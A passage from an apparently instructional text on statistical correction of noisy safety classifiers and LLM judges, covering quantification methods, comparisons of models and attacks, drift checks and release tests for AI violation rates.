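The expectation-maximisation (EM) method of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) starts from the problem with averaged probabilities. The developer could correct the probabilities if the new rate were known, and could calculate the new rate if the probabilities were correct. The method alternates between the two. With yes-or-no verdicts, a provisional rate θ makes the probability that a flag is a violation

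a = θ·q1 / [θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)],

and the probability that a passed response is one

b = θ(1 − q1) / [θ(1 − q1) + (1 − θ)·q0].

The next provisional rate is p·a + (1 − p)·b. Starting from the old 2.0%, with 12% flagged, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Rate going in | A flag counts as | A pass counts as | Rate coming out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.267 | 0.004 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.398 | 0.008 | 5.5% |
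| 3 | 5.5% | 0.507 | 0.012 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 0.578 | 0.016 | 8.3% |
| Limit | 9.9% | 0.663 | 0.023 | 9.9% |

The first round gives the audited-share estimate. Later rounds revise the probability that a flagged item is a violation, and the estimate settles at 9.9% after about nine rounds.

The iteration stops at the adjusted count because the expected flagged share at that rate equals the observed 12%. The two denominators are then 0.12 and 0.88, which cancel against the weights p and 1 − p. The update becomes θ·q1 + θ(1 − q1) = θ, so the next round leaves the estimate unchanged.

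The two methods give different results when the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate. With 4.0% flagged, adjusted count gives −0.65%, while the EM estimate shrinks towards zero, by about a tenth per round near the end. A program that stops once the change falls below 0.01 points would report about 0.1%, a value determined by the stopping rule rather than the batch.

When the classifier outputs scores, the developer makes the same update by multiplying each score's odds by the ratio of the new rate's odds to the old rate's. If the rate rises from 2.0% to 9.9%, this multiplies the odds by 5.4, which raises a probability of 0.267 to 0.663.

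This only works if the scores are calibrated at the old rate, meaning that about 30% of audited responses with a score of 0.3 are violations. Suppose the classifier gives every flagged response a probability of 0.50, but only 26.7% of the flagged responses in the audit are violations. The method then converges to 13.3% on the new batch. On a batch just like the audit, with 2.0% violations, it gives 5.6%. An LLM judge's stated probabilities aren't tied to any particular violation rate, so the developer has to calibrate them on labelled responses first.

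Running the method on labelled responses kept out of the calibration is a cheap test, since it should return roughly their known rate. (On the responses used for calibration it will pass automatically.)

### Two batches with the same flagged rate

All of these methods except the plain count and the plain average give 9.9% when the assumption holds, but their estimates differ when it fails. Suppose the true rate is still 2.0%, but a new kind of harmless request has moved 6% of the responses from the lowest band to the 0.5 to 0.9 band. The four bands now hold 2%, 10%, 9% and 79%, and the flagged rate is again 12%.

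| Method | More violations (true rate 9.9%) | New harmless requests (true rate 2.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Average probability | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Adjusted count | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Median sweep, three thresholds | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Adjusted average probability | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| HDy | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| EM with four bands | 9.9% | 4.4% |

Every estimate in the last column is too high, but the disagreement among them is a warning sign that would not be visible from a single flagged rate. The poor fit is another warning sign, as the best HDy mixture puts 4.3% of responses in the second-highest band, while the batch has 10% there. Smaller disagreements can arise by chance because one of the histograms is based on only 20 audited violations.

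Agreement between the methods, however, is weak evidence that their estimates are correct. If about 8% of the batch were harmless requests that scored just as violations do, the histogram would be identical to that of the batch with 9.9% violations, and every method would give the same estimate as it does for that batch, whether 9.9% or something else.

### Several types of violation

A classifier that distinguishes types of violation can also confuse them with each other. Suppose it assigns verdicts in these proportions:

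| Verdict | Harmless | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95% | 20% | 25% |
| Violence | 3% | 70% | 15% |
| Self-harm | 2% | 10% | 60% |

In a new batch it flags 6.71% of responses as violence and 4.14% as self-harm. If v and s are the true shares, the harmless share is 1 − v − s, and the table gives two equations:

0.0671 = 0.03(1 − v − s) + 0.70v + 0.15s

0.0414 = 0.02(1 − v − s) + 0.10v + 0.60s

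The solution is v = 5.0% and s = 3.0%. This method is adjusted count with a matrix of error rates instead of a single pair, and inverting the matrix gives the solution.

Black-box shift estimation, published by Lipton, Wang and Smola in 2018, solves essentially the same equations for the ratio of each type's new share to its old share. It is called "black box" because it needs only the classifier's verdicts. A developer can use the ratios as weights to retrain the classifier for the new mix. Neither version works if two types produce the same pattern of verdicts, because the equations then don't determine their separate shares. Noisy error rates can also produce negative shares, so the usual software finds the best-fitting shares that are non-negative and sum to 100%.

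Igiraneza and colleagues point out that correcting each type separately against everything else, which looks simpler, breaks the assumption of stable error rates. In an example where violence and self-harm each make up 1% of the audit, the false-positive rate for self-harm is 2.08%. In a new batch with 5% violence and 3% self-harm, that rate rises to 2.41%, because the classifier mistakes a tenth of the violent responses for self-harm. Correcting the new batch with the audit's rate gives an estimate of 3.6% self-harm instead of 3.0%.

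This requires more labels because each column needs its own audited examples. Splitting the 20 violations in the running audit between two types would leave about ten for each.

### Tests under a changing rate

Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, ran the widest comparison, with 24 methods, 40 data sets and more than five million runs. No method was best in every setting. With two classes, median sweep and DyS were among the best. With more than two, all methods did worse, and the best were those that handle several classes at once, including EM and the matrix version of the adjusted average probability. Median sweep and DyS, applied to one class at a time, were not competitive in that setting.

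*LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) describes the design of LeQua 2022, a public competition on Amazon product reviews. In the two-class task, teams received 5,000 labelled reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in 5,000 samples of 250 reviews each. The organisers drew the true shares evenly from 0% to 100%, so most samples differed greatly from the training data. González and colleagues also used reviews, with 5,000 for training and 500 in each test sample, and varied the share of positive reviews in both the training and test data.

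The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | LeQua 2022, two classes | González and colleagues, same rate | González and colleagues, rates 50 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 9.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Average probability | 11.7 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| Adjusted count | 3.7 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Adjusted average probability | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| HDy (LeQua) or DyS (González) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
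| EM | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The EM figure for LeQua is the organisers' baseline. The team that won this task also used EM, with better-calibrated scores, and its error was barely lower, at 2.4 points. The Leiden team's continuous sweep had an error of 3.2 points.

Adjusted count does badly in the last column mainly because a few of its estimates are very far off. González and colleagues traced these errors to training sets in which one class made up only 2% of the reviews, about 100 of 5,000. J was below 0.05 in 46 of the 100 worst cases. The audit in the running example has only 20 violations, so this weakness matters more there than one would expect from the averages.

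In the LeQua task with 28 product categories, the ranking of methods depended on the measure of error. Plain counting had an average absolute error of 1.4 points, lower than adjusted count (1.8) and EM (2.0). But adjusted count and EM had lower relative error, which divides each error by the true share. Relative error gives more weight to mistakes on rare categories, which are usually the ones a safety evaluator cares about.

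These results are good evidence that adjustment helps when rates change a lot, but weaker evidence that it helps with small changes in rare violations. An error of 2.5 points is small when rates range from 0% to 100%, but it is larger than the violation rate in the original audit.

### Tests under other kinds of change

González and colleagues also trained every method on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, keeping the share of positive reviews at 50% in both. The error was 6.5 points for averaging probabilities, 10.7 for plain counting and 20.0 for EM. EM had been the most accurate method when the rate changed, but it was the least accurate here because it adjusted its estimate of the rate to fit the unfamiliar scores.

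Complete replacement is an extreme case. When the share of books differed by half between training and test, EM's error was 3.0 points. When the share of positive reviews also rose from 50% to 75%, EM's error was 3.1 points, while averaging probabilities was off by 11.3. A moderate change of topic is therefore no reason to give up adjustment if the rate has probably changed too.

In another test, closer to what happens with violations, the researchers changed the overall rate of positive reviews by adding or removing only those about books. The same thing would happen in safety evaluation if users asked for help with weapons more often while other misuse stayed constant. The mix of violations would change, and so would the classifier's sensitivity. In the test, all the adjusted methods became less accurate. Plain counting and averaging probabilities became more accurate, but only because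 two errors happened to offset each other.

If the developer has labelled the types separately, this is an ordinary change in several rates, and the developer can correct for it using the matrix of error rates. That is a good reason to record the type of each violation during the audit, even if the developer only plans to publish one overall rate.

Finally, González and colleagues changed the number of stars that counted as positive, which is equivalent to rewriting the rule. Every method got worse as the definitions differed more. The errors could again partly cancel and make a poor method look good. They call this improvement "illusory and accidental", and they see no general way to reliably identify which kind of change has occurred in practice.

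### Can a specially trained classifier do without adjustment?

Some researchers prefer to train a classifier whose counts are right to begin with. Esuli and colleagues explain this kind of approach with a principle from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, which is to solve the problem you have directly, without first solving a harder one. Classifying every response correctly is harder than estimating what share of responses are violations. A classifier may make many mistakes and still give the right count if its false alarms and misses balance, and software can train it for that balance.

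But the balance holds only at the crossover rate. In the running example, a threshold of 0.9 flags 20 of the 1,000 audited responses, 12 violations and 8 false alarms, so the count matches the true rate of 2.0%. In the batch with 9.9% violations, the same threshold flags only 6.7% of responses. Training for balance on the audit can't make the balance hold at other rates unless it makes the classifier perfect.

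The evidence mostly supports adjustment. Schumacher and colleagues found that classifiers trained for quantification did worse on average than the leading methods. Moreo and Sebastiani argued in 2021 that earlier comparisons were unfair to plain counting because researchers had not tuned its classifier for estimating rates. But González and colleagues did tune it, and plain counting's error still reached almost 17 points when the rates were 50 points apart.

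Neural networks that learn from whole samples are a more serious alternative. One of them, QuaNet, had the lowest error in LeQua's two-class task with raw text, at 1.3 points compared with 2.0 for the best version of EM. But it still relies on adjustment, because its inputs include the estimates from adjusted count and EM. It also learned from a large part of 1,000 development samples with known rates, each containing 250 reviews, which is far more data than a developer would get from one audit of 1,000 responses.

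Studies also differ on how much a better classifier helps. Schumacher and colleagues found that tuning the classifier made little difference with two classes but helped with more than two. Igiraneza and colleagues found that errors shrank and intervals narrowed as the classifier got better at separating the classes. Both findings can be true, because tuning often barely changes how well the classifier separates them. Senz and Bunse, who placed first in LeQua's 28-category task, attribute their result mainly to extensive tuning rather than to their modification of EM (*DortmundAI at LeQua 2022*).

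### Intervals for a new batch

Most of these methods produce a single number, so an interval usually comes from a bootstrap that resamples both the labelled set and the new batch, as in the *AuAu* benchmark. Igiraneza and colleagues also keep the numbers of labelled positives and negatives fixed, refit the method each time and take the middle 90% of 1,000 estimates. Resampling only the new batch would treat the error rates as known. In the running example, that would reduce the standard error from about 1.4 points to 0.14, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the audit.

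Their own method, Precise Quantifier, is Bayesian. It sorts scores into bins, jointly estimates each class's share in each bin and the rate in the new batch, and takes the interval from the posterior. They compared it with eleven other methods on simulated scores, HIV antibody data, product and film reviews, and LeQua data. In the simulations, with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, its 90% intervals had sufficient coverage and were narrower than those of every other method once the classifier was fairly strong; EM with a bootstrap came second.

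The advantage appeared when the ratio of labels to batch size exceeded about 0.5, and it disappeared for two of the review data sets with 250 labels and batches of 1,000. The developer has 1,000 labels for a batch of 100,000, a ratio of 0.01, so there is little reason to expect intervals narrower than EM's.

Their advice on bins also needs care when violations are rare. When the researchers distorted the probabilities, bins of equal width gave wider intervals and lower coverage, but bins with equal numbers of labelled items were unaffected. They recommend using eight bins with equal numbers of items. In the running audit, each would hold 125 responses, and the top bin would contain all 60 flags, merging scores that are right 60% of the time with scores that are right 10% of the time. This problem did not come up in the study because its labelled sets were between 46% and 81% positive.

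More detailed scores don't make up for a small audit either. For the batch with 9.9% violations, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of 1.42 points for adjusted count and 1.34 for EM with four bands. Both estimates rely on the same 20 violations. All of these intervals also assume that the scores still behave as they did in the audit. If the scores have changed, an interval can be narrow and still miss the true rate.

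### What a small fresh audit adds

A few new labels can test that assumption directly. It is cheaper to sample flags and passes separately than to label the 200 random responses suggested earlier. At a flagged rate of 12%, the old error rates imply that 66% of flags and 2.3% of passes are violations. The other explanations already given for that flagged rate imply different shares:

| What happened | True rate | Expected violations in 30 flags | Expected violations in 100 passes |
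|---|---|---|---|
| More violations of the old kinds | 9.9% | 20 | 2 |
| New misuse, which lowers sensitivity to 0.50 | 16.5% | 21 | 9 |
| New harmless requests | 2.0% | 4 | 0 or 1 |

A sample of 30 flagged items is enough to detect a large increase in false alarms, but it provides almost no information about violations the classifier has begun to miss. A sample of 100 passed items usually reveals those, but it is sometimes misleading.

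The same 130 labels also give an estimate of the rate that doesn't depend on the old audit. Weighting the two groups by size gives a standard error of about 1.7 points at a true rate of 9.9%, compared with 1.4 for adjusted count, which uses 1,000 old labels and assumes constant error rates. Buying 130 labels a week adds up to 6,760 a year, which may be more than the developer can afford. A reasonable compromise is to use the old audit in routine weeks and buy new labels at regular intervals, as well as whenever the flagged rate jumps, the methods disagree, or the histogram fits badly.

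## Comparing models, attacks and periods with one classifier

Developers usually want to compare violation rates, to learn whether a new model breaks the rule less often than the old one, which attack succeeds most, or whether anything has got worse since last month. These comparisons are harder to correct than a single rate because the classifier may err differently on each side of the comparison. For example, one model may write longer answers or quote more of the user's request, and an update can change a model's style.

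Measuring the classifier's error rates on one model and applying them to all the others saves a lot of labelling. Fiedler calls this shared calibration, and his experiments show that it can produce very inaccurate estimates.

### How a shared correction enlarges a false gap

Suppose models A and B both violate the rule in 2% of responses, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80 on both. Its false-positive rate is 4.5% on A, as in the running example, but 6.5% on B. The classifier then flags 6.0% of A's responses and 8.0% of B's, a gap of 2.0 points between two models with the same violation rate.

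Applying A's error rates to both models in the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 2.0% for A and 4.6% for B, so the correction has widened the false gap to 2.6 points. With the same error rates on both sides, the false-positive rate cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, and what remains is

θ̂_B − θ̂_A = (p_B − p_A)/J.

Dividing the gap by J is right when the gap comes from violations, but here it comes from false alarms, and the division enlarges it by a third. A shared correction also can't change which model looks worse, because J is positive for any useful classifier.

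In Fiedler's notation, the error in B's corrected rate is

[θ_B·Δq1 − (1 − θ_B)·Δq0] / J_A,

where Δq1 and Δq0 are the sensitivity and specificity on B minus those on A. In the example this is 0.98 × 2.0/0.755 = 2.6 points. At a true rate of 2%, a one-point mismatch in the false-positive rate does 49 times as much damage as a one-point mismatch in sensitivity.

The interval gives no warning. For a single rate, nearly all of the uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which has now cancelled. The remaining variance is approximately

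Var(V_B − V_A)/(n·J²) + (p_B − p_A)²·Var(Ĵ)/J⁴,

where V_A and V_B are the verdicts on the two models' responses to the same prompt. With 100,000 scored responses per model, and verdicts that are independent between models, the standard error is 0.34 points. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from 1.9 to 3.3 points, when the true gap is zero.

| Method | Human labels | Average gap found (points) | Standard error (points) |
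|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 0 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Rogan–Gladen with A's error rates | 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.34 |
| Rogan–Gladen with each model's own error rates | 2,000 | 0 | 1.4 |
| PPI++ with each model's own audit | 2,000 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Human labels alone | 2,000 | 0 | 0.63 |

The two methods with the smallest standard errors are the two that give the wrong answer.

### Simulations with a changing judge

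Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differs by 5 percentage points. He counts correct answers rather than violations, so sensitivity here is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer. On each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. He compared four estimates of the gap: the raw gap, Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration, Rogan–Gladen with separate calibration for each model, and PPI++ with separate calibration for each model.

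In one series he varied J on the first model and kept it 0.05 higher on the second. That small mismatch pushed the coverage of the shared correction below 95% even for moderately good judges, and coverage dropped further as J fell. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided much of the bias but were noisy. Coverage for PPI++ stayed near 95% throughout.

In the other series, J was 0.3 on the first model, and Fiedler increased ΔJ, the difference in J between the models, from zero. Even when ΔJ was zero, the raw gap was too small, because a judge with a J of 0.3 shrinks a 5-point gap to 1.5 points. When ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw gap. PPI++ was again comparatively stable. As Fiedler says, these simulations favor separate correction because they satisfy all of its assumptions.

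### Exam answers and a confidently wrong sign

Fiedler also applied the corrections to the MMLU-Pro answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the comparison in which the raw intervals for maths and biology did not contain the true gap. The two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer letter. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labelling budget. The PPI++ column below uses the same total number of labels, split between the two models. All gaps are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

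| Subject and true gap | Judge | Does the interval for ΔJ include zero? | Raw gap | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, +0.3 | Mistral Large | Yes | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, +0.3 | Gemma 4 31B | Yes | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, +4.8 | Mistral Large | No | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
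| Biology, +4.8 | Gemma 4 31B | No | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Law, +2.6 | Mistral Large | Yes | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) |
| Law, +2.6 | Gemma 4 31B | Yes | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) | +1.0 (−7.6 to 9.6) |
| Engineering, +1.2 | Mistral Large | Yes | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |
| Engineering, +1.2 | Gemma 4 31B | Yes | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to 14.8) |

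Biology is the worst case. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind, or 19 at the favourable end of the interval. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was already 12.7 points behind in the raw count, and dividing by Qwen's J increased the gap to 33.

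Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false certainty, but with a J near zero they produced an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overestimated the gap by about 9 to 10 points with both judges. The random split seems to have caused this by producing an unrepresentative audit, and the judges probably did not. The widths of the published intervals imply that Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on the 239 labelled questions, and PPI++ relies heavily on the human labels when the judges are this weak.

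With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw accuracy gap between the two models on law was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6, but only because two errors happened to cancel. The judge overstated each model's accuracy by 39 points.

### What J and ΔJ can reveal

For comparisons, Fiedler recommends reporting ΔJ with its interval, along with sensitivity, specificity and J for each model. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the models should not share a calibration. In that case, or when J is low, he advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

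An interval for ΔJ that includes zero doesn't show that the error rates are equal. The interval included zero in six of the eight rows above, but in four of those six the shared correction's interval still missed the true gap. This is partly due to a lack of data, but differences in the two error rates can also offset each other in J. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 15.9 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, with an interval that clearly excluded zero, but its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher, so much of the difference was lost in the sum. Comparing the two error rates separately is therefore better than relying on ΔJ.

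ΔJ is a particularly poor test when violations are rare. In the example with models A and B it is only −0.02, and with 1,000 labels per model its standard error would be about 0.13, because each sensitivity is estimated from about twenty violations. The difference in false-positive rates, which causes nearly all the error in the comparison, has a standard error of about 1 point, so the audits could barely detect a true difference of 2 points.

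Showing that the models' false-positive rates are close enough to share is harder still. To keep the error from sharing them below half a point, the rates must be within about 0.4 points of each other. Confirming this with a 95% interval would take about 22,000 labeled harmless responses per model, even if the rates were identical. With that many labels, the developer could measure each violation rate directly to within 0.2 points and would not need the classifier.

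A quicker check is to calculate how large a mismatch would explain the whole gap. A raw gap of 2 points could arise if the classifier's false-positive rate were 2 points higher for B than for A, which is plausible. For a raw gap of 20 points, the false-positive rates would have to differ by at least 20 points, and a modest audit of B could rule that out.

### Rankings of attacks

The same problem affects comparisons between attacks on one model, since different attacks produce different kinds of output. Nguyen and colleagues show algebraically that if the judge's error rates differ between two attacks, the less successful one can receive the higher score. Suppose one attack truly succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on both. If its false-positive rate is 5% on the first attack's outputs and 25% on the second's, the measured success rates are 27.5%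 and 36%. Applying the same correction to both cannot restore the order, but correcting each with its own error rates gives 30% and 20%.

Giving one attack more attempts than another can have the same effect, even if the judge's error rates on single responses are the same for both. If a request counts as a success once the judge flags any response to it, every further response is another chance of a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 harmless responses to each, assuming independent errors. With one response per request, it would wrongly count 1%. If the published rate counts requests, the audit therefore has to measure errors on whole requests, with the same number of attempts.

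Chouldechova and colleagues would reject such a comparison even if the classifier's errors were corrected. They require the two underlying quantities to be comparable as well as validly measured. They liken comparing mismatched quantities to comparing a two-year survival rate under one treatment with a three-year rate under another.

The error rates in these examples are invented, but human labels provide evidence that judges' errors do vary this way. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods. A first judge had flagged every one of these responses as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack. On responses to unmodified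 requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so J was −0.10 for the Llama model and 0.16 for the Gemma model.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges do little better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. Their data don't fully support this, because they labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged. This leaves out the obvious refusals, which most judges would classify correctly, so accuracy over all responses could be much higher. Their finding that judge accuracy varies between models and attacks is more useful here.

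For one of the models, they also multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack, and the attack that had looked most successful fell to last. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed successes, which couldn't be estimated because nobody had labelled the unflagged responses. If the judge misses more of one attack's successes than another's, the true order could be different again. Adding judges doesn't remove the need for labels either, because the panel sometimes agreed almost unanimously on behaviours where it was usually wrong.

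### Separate audits and paired prompts

The most reliable remedy is to audit each model separately and apply PPI++ to each audit, but this requires many human labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 3%, a developer using human labels alone would need to label about 3,800 responses per model. PPI++ with the classifier from the example would reduce this to about 3,100 per model, or 6,200 for two models, and each further model would add another 3,100.

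Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise for a given number of labels. If each model violates on 20 of 1,000 audited prompts, and 10 of those prompts are the same, those 10 cancel in the comparison. Only the 20 prompts on which exactly one model violates affect the difference. The standard error of the difference, from human labels alone, is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for separate sets of prompts. Matching that precision with separate sets would require nearly twice as many labels. The gain depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts.

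PPI++ also works on pairs if the developer replaces each label and each verdict in the formula with the difference between the two models on that prompt. To get an interval, the developer can resample whole prompts with the bootstrap described earlier, keeping both models' labels and verdicts for each prompt drawn. Fiedler used 10,000 rounds and resampled the audit and the scored set separately.

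When violations are very rare, an exact test on the human labels is safer. If only B violates on 10 prompts and only A violates on 2, 12 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time.

Pairing removes the noise from the choice of prompts but not the classifier's bias. If the developer pairs the prompts but uses the classifier error rates measured on one model for both models, the interval may become narrower around the wrong difference. Prompt-level results are still worth keeping, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, because nobody can reconstruct the pairs from two published percentages.

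### Correcting within groups of similar responses

Shared calibration is easier to defend if the developer knows why the classifier makes more errors on one model. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 3% of short harmless responses and 10% of long ones, whichever model wrote them. If 21% of A's responses are long and 50% of B's are, the overall false-positive rates are 4.5% and 6.5%, as in the example. The developer can then apply A's error rates for short responses to B's short responses, and do the same for long ones, using the within-group correction that Lee and colleagues suggest.

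This needs only the 1,000 labels from A. The standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for separate Rogan–Gladen corrections and 0.57 for separate PPI++, both of which use 2,000 labels. Most of the noise comes from the long responses, because A's audit contains only about 210 harmless long responses.

The method fails if length is only a proxy for something else that affects the classifier. For example, B's long responses might contain more disclaimers than A's, and the classifier might react to those. A small audit of B's long responses would show whether their false-positive rate is close to 10%.

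### Checking for drift between periods

A comparison over time can go wrong because the classifier has changed or because the responses have. If the classifier has changed, a developer who kept the old responses needs no new labels and can rescore both periods and the stored audit with the current version.

Changed responses require new labels, and a small audit can detect only large changes. With 100 random responses a month, the false-positive rate has a standard error of about 2 points. A rise from 4.5% to 6.5% would usually go unnoticed, and the rate would have to reach roughly 11% for the rise to have an 80% chance of being detected in a single month. Pooling several months makes slow drift easier to detect. Comparisons with the original audit are also limited by its size. Its false-positive rate is based on only 980 harmless responses, so detecting the 2-point rise with 80% probability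 would take about 8,500 new harmless responses.

Investigating a sudden jump takes fewer labels, because it needs only the kind of small audit of flags and passes used for a new batch. If the flagged rate rises from 6.0% to 8.0% after a model update, 40 random flags should contain about 18 violations if violations have become more common, and about 8 if only the false-positive rate has risen. Labelling 40 flags would also help to explain a gap between models A and B.

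## Testing whether the violation rate is below a limit

Suppose the developer may release the model only if the evidence shows that its violation rate is below a limit, α. The null hypothesis is that the rate is α or higher, and the model passes only if the data would be surprising under that hypothesis.

The test can go wrong in two ways. A false pass (type I error) releases a model that breaks the rule too often and harms people as a result. A false fail (type II error) holds back a model that is good enough. The developer caps the chance of a false pass at the significance level, usually 5%, but there is no such cap for false fails. The chance that a good enough model passes (the test's power) depends on how informative the data are.

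The cap applies to each bad model that takes the test, so it does little to limit the share of released models that are bad. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) considers 1,000 bad candidates for every 10 good ones. If the bad candidates all have violation rates exactly at the limit, a 5% test passes about 50 of them and at most 10 good ones, so at least five in six released models are bad.

### The exact test on human labels

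The simplest test uses only the audit labels. If the violation rate were exactly α, the chance of finding x or fewer violations among m random responses would be

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(m, k)·αᵏ(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from m. The model passes if this chance is 5% or less. This binomial test involves no approximation, but it needs independent random responses and correct labels.

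The running audit found 20 violations in 1,000 responses. If the true violation rate were 5%, the chance of finding 20 or fewer would be about one in a million, so the model easily passes a 5% limit. It would have passed with up to 38 violations. If the true rate were 2.5%, the chance would be 18%, so the model fails a 2.5% limit. It would have passed that limit only with 16 or fewer violations. With 20 violations, the lowest limit it could pass is about 2.9%.

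### Translating the limit into a flagged rate

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, bring in the scored set by moving the limit onto the scale of the classifier's flags. In the running example it goes like this:

1. Calculate the flagged rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce: α' = (1 − q0) + J·α. For a limit of 5%, this is 4.49 + 0.755 × 5 = 8.27%.
2. Lower that figure to allow for sampling error in the scored set and in both error rates. At the 5% significance level, the critical flagged rate is

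c = α' − 1.645·√[ α'(1 − α')/n + α²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − α)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 ].

3. Pass the model if its flagged rate is below c.

| Limit | Flagged rate at the limit | Margin (points) | Critical flagged rate | Model with 5.5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.27% | 1.28 | 6.99% | Passes |
| 2.5% | 6.38% | 1.13 | 5.25% | Fails |

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction in another form. Dividing the margin by J shows that the model passes the 5% limit if its corrected rate is below 3.3%, and the 2.5% limit if that rate is below 1.0%. The corrected rate was 1.34%.

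### How firm the 5% guarantee is

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a false pass is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√m1 and 1/√m0, with an unspecified constant in front. This is weaker than their claim that the test controls false passes in finite samples. With 20 audited violations, 1/√20 is 0.22, so the theorem alone guarantees nothing useful. The remainder comes from treating the estimates as normally distributed, and they acknowledge that this approximation can fail when the audit is tiny or failures are rare.

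How much this matters depends on the classifier. Suppose the true rate equals a limit of 2% and the audit contains 20 violations and 980 harmless responses. With the running classifier, which has a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the chance of a false pass is about 4% by direct calculation. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the chance would be about 8%. Sensitivity would then be the main source of error. If the classifier happens to catch 19 or 20 of the 20 violations in the audit, its sensitivity looks both high and precisely known.

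Feng and colleagues suggest exact (Clopper–Pearson) bounds for such cases. A cautious test can use the lower bound for each error rate in the formula for α', since lower values make the test harder to pass. For the 5% limit, this gives a critical flagged rate of about 5.7%, and the running model still narrowly passes.

The test's 5% error rate is also an average over audits. The theorem is worded as if the rate were conditional on the audit, but the proof averages over the errors in q1 and q0. Suppose the audit had found 60 false alarms instead of 44, as about one audit in a hundred would. If the developer kept that audit and redrew the scored set many times, a model exactly at the 5% violation limit would pass about 94% of the time. The proof also assumes that responses are independent.

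Feng and colleagues describe a false pass of this kind. A small Qwen model misclassified 41% of tweets in a hate-speech data set, and the limit was 30%. In an audit of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all 8 of the model's errors but also 9 of its 17 correct answers. The estimated false-positive rate was therefore 53%, higher than the 44.7% of answers that the judge flagged in the scored set, so the model passed. A test using only the human labels correctly failed it.

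This result looks more like the product of an unrepresentative audit sample than of the judge systematically missing errors, as the paper claims. The judge flagged 68% of the audited items, and fewer than one in forty random audits of that size would have a flag rate this far from the scored set's. Calculating the corrected error rate before running the test would have revealed a problem, because it comes out at −17%, and a rate can't be negative.

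### What estimating the error rates costs

If the developer knew the classifier's error rates exactly, only the first term under the square root would remain. The critical flagged rate for the 2.5% limit would rise from 5.25% to 6.25%, and the running model would pass that limit and any other down to about 1.5%. Feng and colleagues call the difference in power between tests with known and estimated error rates the "oracle gap". They prove that every test of their kind with estimated error rates has this gap when the scored set is large.

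The next table gives the approximate chance that a model with a true violation rate of 2% passes, using the running classifier, 1,000 audited responses and 100,000 scored ones. Each test's margin is based on the variance at the limit.

| Test | Limit 3% | Limit 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 29% | 90% |
| PPI | 41% | Over 99% |
| Human labels alone | 60% | Over 99% |
| PPI++ | 72% | Over 99% |
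| Error rates known exactly | Over 99% | Over 99% |

(The exact binomial test gives 56% for the 3% limit.)

Feng and colleagues derive when their test has more power than human labels alone, for a large audit and an even larger scored set:

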